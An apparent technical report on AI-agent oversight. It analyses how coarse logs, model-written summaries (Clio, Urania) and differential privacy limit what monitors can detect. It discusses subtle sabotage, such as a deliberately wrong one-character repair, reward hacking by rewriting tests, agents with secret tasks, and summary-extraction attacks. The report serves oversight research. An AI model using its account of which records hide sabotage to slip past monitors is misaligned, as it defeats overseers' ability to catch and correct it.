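The gap *D* − *F* is 89.9 points for the detailed record and 60 points for the coarse one. Both figures would look respectable in a report, but the overseer's work takes an afternoon with the detailed record and three months with the coarse one.

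If π is the share of all sessions that are bad, then by Bayes' rule the share of flags that are correct is π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*). With π at 0.05%, (1 − π)*F* is much larger than π*D* unless *F* is tiny.

Computer security had this problem long before AI agents did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network with a million log entries a day and two break-ins, each touching about ten entries. If every ten entries count as one event, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are genuine.

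The detection rate matters much less than the false positive rate. When Axelsson lowered the detection rate from 100% to 70%, keeping false positives at 1 in 100,000, the share of alarms that were genuine fell only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed break-ins, limit such a system. Several detectors with published test results at the time had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those detectors are out of date, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the technology.

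Total variation can mislead in the other direction too. A total variation of 10 points could mean that the best monitor flags 10% of bad sessions and no good ones, which would be very useful, or that it flags 55% of bad sessions and 45% of good ones, which would be close to useless. For this reason, *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), a paper about attacks on the privacy of training data, derives a separate bound for low false positive rates.

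The same arithmetic gives "unprovable" a more exact meaning. Before anyone looks at a record, the odds that a session is bad are 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. A record multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, *B*(*r*)/*G*(*r*), which is how many times more common the record is among bad sessions than good ones. A flag from the detailed monitor has a likelihood ratio of 90% / 0.1% = 900, which raises the odds to about 900 to 2,000, so the flagged session is still more likely to be harmless.

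To be 95% sure before it accuses anyone, the shop needs odds of 19 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 38,000. Even a monitor that flags every bad session would have to flag fewer than one harmless session in 38,000. Very few summaries of an agent's behaviour could provide evidence that strong. And as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out about detectors of AI-written text, when either source could have produced an observation, it is impossible to be certain which one did.

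So even the better of the two monitors raises flags that the overseer cannot prove, although the failure is obvious. If the content is gone, the overseer again has to choose between ignoring flags and penalising innocent customers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security.

### Blackwell's theorem

Total variation summarizes a record in a single number, which may leave out something an overseer cares about. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose.

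Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used the word "experiment" for any observation whose outcome depends on an unknown fact. A log is an experiment in this sense, and the unknown fact is whether the session was good or bad. One log is a **garbling** of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing anything more about the session. In symbols, there must be a table *K*, where *K*(*r*, *s*) is the probability of replacing the record *r* with the record *s*, such that

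*B*′(*s*) = Σ *B*(*r*) *K*(*r*, *s*)  and  *G*′(*s*) = Σ *G*(*r*) *K*(*r*, *s*)

*B*′ and *G*′ are the frequencies in the garbled log, and the sums run over all records *r* in the original. The same *K* has to apply to good and bad sessions, because a replacement that depended on whether the session was bad would add evidence. Coarsening is the simplest kind of garbling, in which every *r* has one fixed replacement. Adding random noise is another kind, which is why differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to protect individuals, also limits what a monitor can detect.

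By Blackwell's theorem, a log *L*′ is a garbling of a log *L* if and only if every decision-maker does at least as well with *L* as with *L*′, whatever their prior beliefs and however bad each mistake would be for them. If *L*′ is a garbling of *L*, anyone with *L* can produce *L*′ from it and then follow whatever rule they would have used with *L*′. More surprisingly, if *L*′ is not a garbling of *L*, then *L*′ is the better log for some decision.

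Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible states, which here are good and bad sessions. Sherman and Stein extended it to more states when the number of outcomes is finite, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. With two states, *L* is the better log for every purpose if, at each false positive rate, its best detection rate is at least as high as that of *L*′.

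An example in QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows a loss that total variation does not detect. If we apply the example's numbers to monitoring, the original log labels sessions "clean", "unclear" or "suspicious". The garbled log has no "unclear" label, so a coin toss assigns those sessions to "clean" or "suspicious".

| | Good sessions | Bad sessions |
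|---|---|---|
| Original: clean / unclear / suspicious | 60% / 30% / 10% | 10% / 30% / 60% |
| Garbled: clean / suspicious | 75% / 25% | 25% / 75% |

Both logs have a total variation of 50 points. But an overseer with the original log can catch 60% of bad sessions at a false positive rate of 10% by flagging only the "suspicious" ones. With the garbled log, the overseer can reduce false positives to 10% only by ignoring some of the "suspicious" labels at random, which lowers the detection rate to 30%.

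The theorem leaves many pairs of logs unranked, including the summary and the event metadata of the shop's session. In *Blackwell Boundaries*, Liu (2026) constructs an example with honest sessions and two kinds of misconduct. Each log has only two possible entries, and the table shows how often the first one appears.

| | Log 1 | Log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sessions | 50% | 50% |
| Misconduct A | 20% | 40% |
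| Misconduct B | 80% | 73% |

Log 1 separates each kind of misconduct from honest work more clearly. But if A and B are equally common and the overseer doesn't know which to expect, bad sessions as a group produce the first entry 50% of the time in log 1, the same rate as honest sessions, so the misconduct is invisible. In log 2 the figure is 57%, which leaves a faint signal. Liu shows that an overseer who has to choose between an audit and letting the agent continue can do better with log 2. Someone who tested the logs against one known failure at a time would therefore have picked the wrong one for that overseer.

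Blackwell's ordering also applies to the one-line verdicts that some overseers receive. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models any message that a monitoring system reports as a garbling of the evidence the system collected. If a classifier reads a whole transcript and reports "no concerns", that verdict is a garbling of the transcript and can't be more informative than it. But the verdict usually isn't a garbling of the event metadata, so it can be far more informative than the metadata despite being shorter.

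### Which categories the log keeps

The shop could choose between a log with twenty labels, one for each tool its agent can use, and a log with only two labels, "sent data to approved destinations only" and "sent data elsewhere". Suppose it wants to catch an agent that uploads customer records to the wrong company. The agent does this with the same upload tool it uses every day, and it uses each of the twenty tools as often in bad sessions as in good ones.

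The log with twenty labels then has a total variation of zero. If 90% of bad sessions and 0.1% of good ones get the second label in the other log, that log has a total variation of almost 90 points and would produce 4.5 true flags and 10 false ones, as in the earlier example. For a failure that involves an unusual tool and no outside transfer, the log with twenty labels would have the higher total variation.

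Adding fields to a log helps only if they distinguish sessions that looked the same before. Mahran proves this for sets of monitors, showing that another monitor adds something exactly when it distinguishes two cases that the others combined cannot. By the same reasoning, adding a duration field does not help if the log already has start and end times.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) provide experimental evidence on this in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They had AI agents write programs for tasks such as arcade games and server management, along with checks meant to detect when something went wrong. They then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, the agents' own checks missed 52% of the failures.

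The researchers kept the programs fixed and gave the checks more statistics from the recorded runs. Adding statistics they knew the change affected cut the misses to 4%, while adding the same number of unrelated statistics left them at 50%. The study used broken programs, not misbehaving agents, but the monitoring problem is similar.

They found that thirty-two statistics drawn at random also cut the misses to 4%. Choosing categories carefully matters most when an organisation can keep only a few and knows which failures it is worried about. If it doesn't know, keeping a varied set is a reasonable substitute.

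In principle, two labels are enough to preserve all of the total variation between good and bad sessions. One label covers transcripts more typical of bad sessions than of good ones, and the other covers the rest. Pensia and colleagues describe this as Scheffé's test. But to apply the labels, somebody has to know what bad sessions look like and read the content before it is discarded. An organisation can't get the same result by picking two convenient tool names.

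Even these ideal labels can destroy the most valuable evidence. The following table uses frequencies of the kind that Pensia and colleagues analyse, with shop labels attached:

| What the session did | Good sessions | Bad sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payments database | 0% | 1% |
| Didn't, and made at most five tool calls | 50% | 48% |
| Didn't, and made more than five tool calls | 50% | 51% |

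The two labels that preserve total variation merge the first row with the third. Flagging every session with the merged label picks out 52% of bad sessions and 50% of good ones, a gap of 2 points, and no flag proves that a session is bad. With the labels "read the payments database" and "didn't", the monitor flags only 1% of bad sessions and no good ones. The gap is 1 point, but every flag is correct. An overseer who has to justify each accusation should prefer the second pair.

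### Where real oversight departs from the theory

The mathematics assumes an ideal reader who knows both *G* and *B* and uses every detail of the record. It can therefore prove that a task is impossible, but not that an actual monitor will succeed at a possible one. In one of the Seaquest programs, for example, a check confirmed that the submarine picked up a diver whenever it reached one. After the change, the divers swam away and the submarine never reached another, so the check never ran. It raised no alarm as the number of rescues fell to zero, even though the evidence was in the record.

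Broad instructions produced the opposite failure. When Cao and colleagues told the agents to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors missed nothing but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal runs. Their detection rate was only 0.2 points higher than their false-positive rate, barely better than flagging every run. Actual language-model monitors can also get worse when they receive more text, as Anthropic found with its auto mode classifier.

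Nobody knows *B* well either, because bad sessions are rare. If a monitor catches all five bad sessions in a test, its detection rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. If it raises no false alarms in 3,000 harmless sessions, its false positive rate could still be 0.1%. The figures in the base-rate example are therefore hard to verify for any real monitor, and an overseer should be wary of a vendor that quotes them from a small test.

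Blackwell's theorem also doesn't account for the time it takes to read a record. A full transcript is at least as informative as any record derived from it, but a reviewer with ten minutes can read only about 2,500 of its 30,000 words, and may well decide better from a good summary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that with groups of agents, piecing together what the whole system did can overload a human reviewer even when every action is in a readable log. False alarms can also make reviewers stop paying attention. Axelsson suspected, based on studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills, that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If so, reviewers might ignore even the detailed monitor in the base-rate example, since 69% of its flags are false.

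The last assumption is that agents behave the same way whatever the overseer records. If they don't, *B* can change after the organisation introduces a log, and a detection rate from an earlier test may be too high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring agents' reasoning and messages can pressure agents to communicate in ways the overseer can't read. An overseer should therefore repeat the tests after any change to the agent or the log.

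Adaptation can also work in the overseer's favour. Liu models an agent that weighs what it would gain from misconduct against how likely it is to lose access after an audit, and how soon. Even a fairly weak signal can deter such an agent if the penalty is large. The model doesn't address the empirical question of whether today's AI agents respond to penalties this way. Penalties wouldn't deter an invisible failure in any case, because an agent whose bad sessions produce the same records as its good ones is equally likely to be penalised for either.

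## Summaries and clusters written by a model

A summary could reveal the shop's misdirected parcels, which event metadata can't. The agent's transcript contains both the original order forms and the addresses the agent wrote, so a model summarizing it could report that "the agent replaced 212 addresses with the wrong ones". The overseer would then learn of the failure without reading anyone's address. This works only if the model detects the mismatch and includes it in the summary, and if no later privacy step removes the sentence.

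### How Clio builds its clusters

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain that Anthropic built it to learn how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. **Extracting facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its language, its length or the task the user wanted done. Ordinary code can count the messages. For the task, a small model reads the conversation and writes a short description, with instructions to leave out private information.
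2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into *k* groups of near neighbours.
3. **Dropping small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Naming.** A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster, plus some from other clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
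5. **Checking privacy.** A model rates each cluster summary from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score too low.

Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones. The shop's session might end up in a cluster called "Debug and repair online shop software", along with several hundred other sessions. An analyst would see the cluster's title, summary and size, but nothing about the 212 customers.

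Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Nearly all of that pays for having the small model read the conversations. If each transcript were 40,000 tokens long, like the shop's, the same run would cost about $1,000.

Staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20.

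Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, which is the set an overseer would care most about. The researchers partly blame the test data, because Claude was evasive when writing about these topics and some of the categories overlapped.

These tests also measured only whether Clio got the topic right. An overseer would rather know whether the agent did something its user hadn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the published accuracy figures don't cover questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour.

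To test privacy, the researchers ran an automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. The auditor had scored 98% on a separate test set of 1,237 examples.

### What minimum cluster sizes hide

If a system drops every cluster with fewer than 50 accounts, it will drop a cluster of 49 accounts that misuse an agent in the same unusual way. It will also drop a cluster of 10,000 sessions from one account, however harmful they are. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

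When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check, links the results to accounts, and restricts access to a small number of authorised staff. In one such run, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. A cluster that large might have met the usual minimums, but without the links, Anthropic would not have known which accounts to investigate.

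Clusters can also reveal another monitor's mistakes. The researchers compared a model's rating of how concerning each cluster was with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Both mistakes would be hard to find from the classifiers' flags alone.

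Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the tool on 250,000 conversations from one week. Political and social topics made up 5.75% of US conversations, while requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%, which would be about five conversations in a sample of 250,000. A yes-or-no question about every conversation can count cases this rare, but there are too few of them to form a cluster of 50.

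### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic uses a different method to examine a single account in depth. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might then be part of a software test or a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their ads. A classifier that scores one request at a time can't distinguish the two, and adding up thousands of low scores doesn't help much.

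*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes a system in which a model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries in one prompt, usually all from one user, and report on the overall pattern. The report can reveal suspicious behavior that looks innocent in a single interaction, such as one account clicking on ads 5,000 times.

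The report also cites specific interactions as evidence and assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person reviews the report. The reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others, because a model could cite only the few interactions that fit a mistaken conclusion.

Sumers and colleagues also wanted to catch harms that nobody had listed in advance. A classifier usually learns a fixed set of harms, but they told the summarising model to flag anything plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which their instructions had not specifically covered.

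Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues call the results for reports on whole accounts highly reliable but give no figures. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), an outside study, found that this method helped monitors recognise malicious computer use, with a larger gain for the newer of two Claude models.

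A summary can't contain more evidence about a session than its transcript, so if a monitor does better with summaries, it must be because of how it uses the evidence. One reason is that a model can compare hundreds of summaries at once, and another may be that summaries contain less to distract it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when shown less, as Anthropic found with auto mode.

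This method by itself does little to protect privacy. Sumers and colleagues put the summaries under the same access rules as the original text, which suggests they consider the summaries about as sensitive.

### What the summary leaves out

If a 4% error rate held where one session in 10,000 was bad, there would be 400 unreliable summaries for every bad session. Most of those would describe harmless work, but the overseer couldn't tell which ones.

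Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. In the Clio tests, the most common problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which helps an overseer as long as the model detects the harm. Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its Claude.ai service cover several topics. If an agent spent four hours fixing a website and five minutes copying customer data, the whole session would probably be classified as website maintenance.

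Some summaries are designed to omit details. *Hodoscope* (2026), a system for finding misbehaviour by agents, reduces each action to about ten words on what the agent did and ten on why. Its instructions call for generic phrases such as "replace a function argument", so that the same action in two different programs gets nearly the same summary. This makes an unusual kind of action easier to find among thousands. But if the misconduct lies in which argument the agent replaced, the summary won't show it.

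A model can also report problems that aren't there. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will report a fault in every one. Anthropic warns that labels also tend to exaggerate, so a correct answer without caveats may be labeled "overconfidence". It advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

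The privacy rules make these mistakes hard to correct. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. Nobody could check an odd result by reading the underlying conversations. The researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's poor wording had distorted them.

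Without the original, a wrong summary looks as convincing as a right one. Hierarchical summarisation has an advantage because its citations let an authorised reviewer check the original.

### What a digest can still leak

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could get private facts out of Clio's cluster summaries. They ran a local copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. Their simulated attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, planted conversations in the data, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the published summaries.

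With the most vulnerable set of models, the attacker extracted the disease from 65% of the medical chats and was almost never wrong. With Claude models, the figure was 17%. Larger samples gave more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of chats that leaked fell from 26% in a sample of 1,000 to 2% in a sample of 100,000.

The automated privacy check caught none of the 163 leaking clusters that the researchers gave it, and it gave more than half of them the best possible score. Its rationale was that age, sex and a common illness don't identify anyone, which is true of each fact alone but not necessarily of all three together. Clio's earlier test counted private information in much the same way, so its count of zero doesn't rule out this kind of leak.

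Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, because Anthropic announces the period a study covers only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers with access would know a study's design in advance. Both points seem fair. The experiment shows that the automated protections can fail, but it doesn't measure how often an attack on the live system would succeed.

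Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will hide more of the rare behaviour.

If text in a conversation can change what a summary reveals, as in this attack, it might also hide something from an overseer. Sumers and colleagues keep their exact prompt secret to make attacks on their summarising model harder.

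### Differential privacy and its limit on detection

Removing small groups doesn't always hide them. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report omits the last category, anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding randomness to whatever an organisation publishes, so that any result is almost as likely whether or not a particular record was in the data. An outsider who sees the result then learns very little about that record, whatever else they know.

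Let *x* be a set of records and *x*′ the same set with one record added or removed. A process *M* that turns records into a published result is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

If ε (epsilon) is 0, one record can't change the probability of a result by more than δ (delta), a small allowance that is often 1 in 100,000 or less. If ε is 1, one record can make a result at most e (about 2.718) times as likely, plus δ.

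The limit on oversight follows directly. Suppose a monitor sees only the published result, and let *E* be all the results that make it raise a flag. Let *x* include one bad session and *x*′ be the same data without it. The left side is then the chance of a flag when the bad session is there, or the detection rate *D*. The probability on the right is the chance of a flag when it isn't, or the false positive rate *F*. So

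*D* ≤ e^ε · *F* + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can't exceed 2.7%. A better monitor wouldn't raise this limit, because anything computed only from the published result has the same privacy guarantee. The limit doesn't apply to anyone who can read the transcripts.

For two bad sessions, we can apply the definition twice, removing one session each time. This multiplies the false positive rate by e^ε twice. For *k* sessions, the limit becomes

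*D* ≤ e^(*k*ε) · *F* + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε))

The definition also works in reverse, so the chance of no flag can't change too quickly either. This gives a second limit, which becomes the tighter one as the first approaches 100%.

Suppose the shop's agents should never read the payments database. Each day the shop publishes the number of sessions in which one did, plus random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is usually close to zero but occasionally large. With ε = 1, about half of the noise values lie between −0.7 and 0.7. If the overseer investigates whenever the published number is above 3.9, false alarms will occur on 1% of days.

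| Sessions that read the payments database | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate with the noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

One forbidden session is almost undetectable, while ten are almost certain to raise a flag, because the noise is the same size in both cases. The shop wants a single session hidden if it belongs to a patient or a whistleblower, but not if it belongs to a thief, and the noise hides it equally well in either case.

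### Urania

At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a differentially private counterpart of Clio. A model still summarises each conversation, but the clustering algorithm adds noise when it chooses cluster centres. Urania also adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters that seem too small. For each conversation sampled from a remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the cluster's summary.

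That last model never sees a conversation, so it has no private details to repeat. The total ε is the sum of the values for clustering, sizes and keywords, plus any used to make the keyword list. The guarantee holds however badly the models behave, whereas Clio depends on models following instructions.

The researchers tested Urania on a public collection of about a million chats. With ε at about 17, it found 72% of the topics that a simplified Clio found. With ε at about 5, it found 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

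An ε of 5 is weak protection because, by the formula above, it would allow a detection rate of up to 99% for a single session with 1% false positives. Even with such weak protection, Urania lost most of the topics, largely because its noisy clustering placed many centres far from any conversations.

Cluster labels can also be vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. Yet when a model compared the two systems' summaries, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. An overseer shouldn't take a clear, fluent label as a sign that the system kept the important facts.

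Urania resisted the attack better than Clio did. In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, the attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time against Urania when ε was 25, compared with 100% against Clio. When ε was 50, the answers against Urania were always right with one set of models.

The guarantee also applies to each conversation, not each person. ε is ten times as large for someone with ten conversations in the data, so regular users get less protection than occasional ones. For the same reason, a customer who misuses an agent every day is easier to detect than one who does it once.

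Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. It reports roughly 800 clusters, after dropping any with fewer than 50 conversations, and keeps ε at or below 0.04 for all its statistics combined.

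If δ is negligible, an ε of 0.04 means that one conversation could raise a 1% chance of a flag to only 1.04%. By the group formula, near-certain detection would be theoretically possible only with about 115 conversations or more. Since 115 is a small fraction of 2.1 million conversations, the study could still describe how people make adverts, lesson materials and viral pictures. Similar statistics could reveal a fault that made a popular agent misdirect parcels at thousands of shops, but not the same fault at one shop on one afternoon.

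## Subtle sabotage

Suppose the agent at that shop sent the parcels to the wrong homes on purpose. The event metadata would look the same as for a mistake, but the shop would have a bigger problem. The shop could correct a mistake and carry on, but an agent that sabotages its work may have done so in other sessions too.

In subtle sabotage, an agent deliberately makes its work worse while the work still looks ordinary. The sabotage is deliberate if the agent could have done the job properly and the damage serves some aim, whether or not the agent has an inner life. That aim might come from an attacker's planted instruction or from a flaw in the agent's training.

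An honest error can do the same damage as sabotage. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examines how models damage documents that people give them to edit. The study's run log keeps the order of the tool calls but omits file contents to save space. A run that preserved a document and a run that corrupted it can therefore both appear as "read, read, write, finish", and a monitor would have to check the documents to tell them apart.

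Subtle sabotage often leaves no mark in a fairly coarse log, though reward hacking and open destruction can. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success. If the shop's agent rewrote a test so that its broken code would pass, its goal would be to pass the test, and the missing apartment numbers would be a side effect. A log with file names would show the edit to the test. Open destruction, such as deleting the customer table, doesn't look like ordinary work, and a log with tool names would show the deletion.

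### A difference of one character

The shop's bug came from code that splits an address at every comma and keeps only the first two parts. Suppose the order form allows up to four parts, but none of the 212 damaged addresses has more than three. The agent could then repair the line in either of these ways:

```
before      address = parts[:2]
correct     address = parts[:4]
wrong       address = parts[:3]
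```

The number sets how many parts of an address to keep. Both repairs change a single character and restore all 212 addresses. Both also pass the tests if none includes a four-part address. With either repair, the agent can make the same five calls in the same time and send the same 14 KB to the database. The wrong repair does no harm until a customer with a four-part address places an order, perhaps weeks later.

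The overseer has two things to find out, namely whether the repair is wrong and, if so, whether the agent meant it to be.

| Level of record | Correct or wrong repair? | Mistake or sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate, category label or event metadata | Same record | Same record |
| Summary | Same, unless the summarising model checks the repair against the order form | Same, unless the reasoning reveals the aim and the summary mentions it |
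| Action record | Differs by one character | Usually the same |
| Transcript | Differs by one character | May differ, if the reasoning reflects why the agent chose 3 |

The wrong repair is invisible in the metadata, so a better monitor wouldn't help. It first reliably appears in the action record, but to recognize it there, a monitor has to know that the order form allows four parts.

The aim of the sabotage may not appear anywhere in the records. Linking many sessions could give the overseer a hint, since honest mistakes would be unlikely to keep helping the same outsider. But someone has to find the mistakes first, for example by reading randomly chosen sessions. The shop can fix its code without knowing the aim, but it can't sensibly decide whether to keep using the agent.

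### Monitors with and without the agent's reasoning

Several experiments have measured how much monitors gain from reading an agent's reasoning. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which studied a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. Their monitor, the weaker model GPT-4o, caught far more reward hacking when it read the reasoning model's thinking than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

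Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, turned this comparison into a broader set of tests. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some chosen property of an agent's actions, and they test it in three ways:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change the agent's input, for example by adding a hint, and confirm that its behaviour changes. The monitor then has to detect the hint's influence.
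- **Process.** The monitor looks for the steps that a solution requires.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor predicts something about the output, such as whether an action might be harmful.

Guan and colleagues also found that reasoning helped monitors, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of their tests on 12 models and withheld the final answer from the monitor so that it couldn't infer the property from that answer.

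The clearest published numbers come from *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026). A looped model runs each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing more reasoning. The researchers planted a hint in each question and had a monitor judge whether the hint had produced the answer, based on the final response alone, the reasoning alone, and both together.

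Their score adjusts for correct answers the model would have given without the hint. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the hint and 20% without it, at least 60 of every 80 correct answers, or 75%, are due to the hint. A monitor that attributes 60% of the correct answers to the hint then scores 60/75, or 80%. The researchers cap the score at 100%.

For the larger of their two main models, at its usual number of loops, the average scores were as follows:

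| What the monitor read | All eight tasks | Three tasks where the hint was a condition to consider | Five tasks where the hint was the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final response | 36% | 86% | 6% |
| Reasoning | 72% | 99% | 56% |
| Both | 75% | almost 100% | 60% |

The overall average combines two very different results. A condition usually changes what the response says, so a monitor can detect its influence without the reasoning. But when the hint is the correct answer, a model that copies it and a model that works the problem out give the same response. In that case, reading the reasoning raised the score from 6% to 56%, which still leaves a lot undetected. Telling sabotage from a mistake is a similar problem, because the action is the same and only the reason differs.

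The score doesn't count false alarms, which seriously limits its use to an overseer. A monitor that attributed every correct answer to the hint would score 100%. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and they answered questions instead of doing an agent's work.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, studied behavior closer to real sabotage. They collected 7,500 runs in which agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in realistic computer environments. In half the runs, the agent had a secret second task, such as leaking account details. The monitors read the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, but not the agent's reasoning or its secret instruction. They rated each run from 1 to 10 for suspicion.

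The two monitors that did best in development scored 0.85 and 0.87 in this test. The score is the average detection rate as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 20%, so guessing would score 0.1. These are good results, but an overseer who expects five bad sessions in 10,000 could tolerate only the lowest false positive rates in that range, because a 20% rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

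Storf and colleagues also gave monitors the agent's reasoning. Detection improved in runs where the agent stated its secret task in its reasoning but its tool calls contained no evidence of it. They don't report the size of the improvement, so this result supports the earlier findings only qualitatively.

Better instructions soon stopped improving the monitors. The researchers chose the best of 15 prompts, then refined it by hand and with automatic tools, mostly without further gain. Training an open model on the task hit a similar ceiling. The researchers suspect a general limit on monitors that see only external behaviour. We would expect such a limit if the action record lacked some of the evidence. The researchers also consider other explanations, including the limits of prompting and flaws in their artificial training data.

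The experiment was easier than an overseer's job in two ways. The researchers called the secret tasks "clearly egregious", and software checks confirmed that the agent had completed them. The researchers discarded about 49% of the runs with a secret task because they failed those checks. Without a completed task, the researchers couldn't tell an agent that had tried and failed from one that had ignored the instruction. The shop has no such check and doesn't know what secret task to check for.

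### From action records to category logs

All of these experiments compare monitors given the reasoning with monitors given the actions or outputs. None tests a log of category labels, so they don't show how much detection falls when an organisation keeps only labels.

A label that software derives from the tool's name adds nothing to the action record, so by Blackwell's theorem an ideal monitor can't do better with the labels than with the actions. Where the actions reveal almost nothing, as in the five tasks with a score of 6%, such labels can't reveal more. This limit doesn't apply to a label from a classifier that has read the reasoning.

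How much monitors would lose by seeing only labels depends on the sabotage. In the experiment by Storf and colleagues, one secret task was to forward sensitive emails outside the organisation, which event metadata might show if it included destinations. Another was to add a backdoor, or hidden way in, to a cloud configuration while doing a routine job on it. A log with the label "file edit" would show nothing unusual. Researchers could measure the loss directly by stripping the 7,500 runs down to tool names, times and sizes and testing the monitors again.

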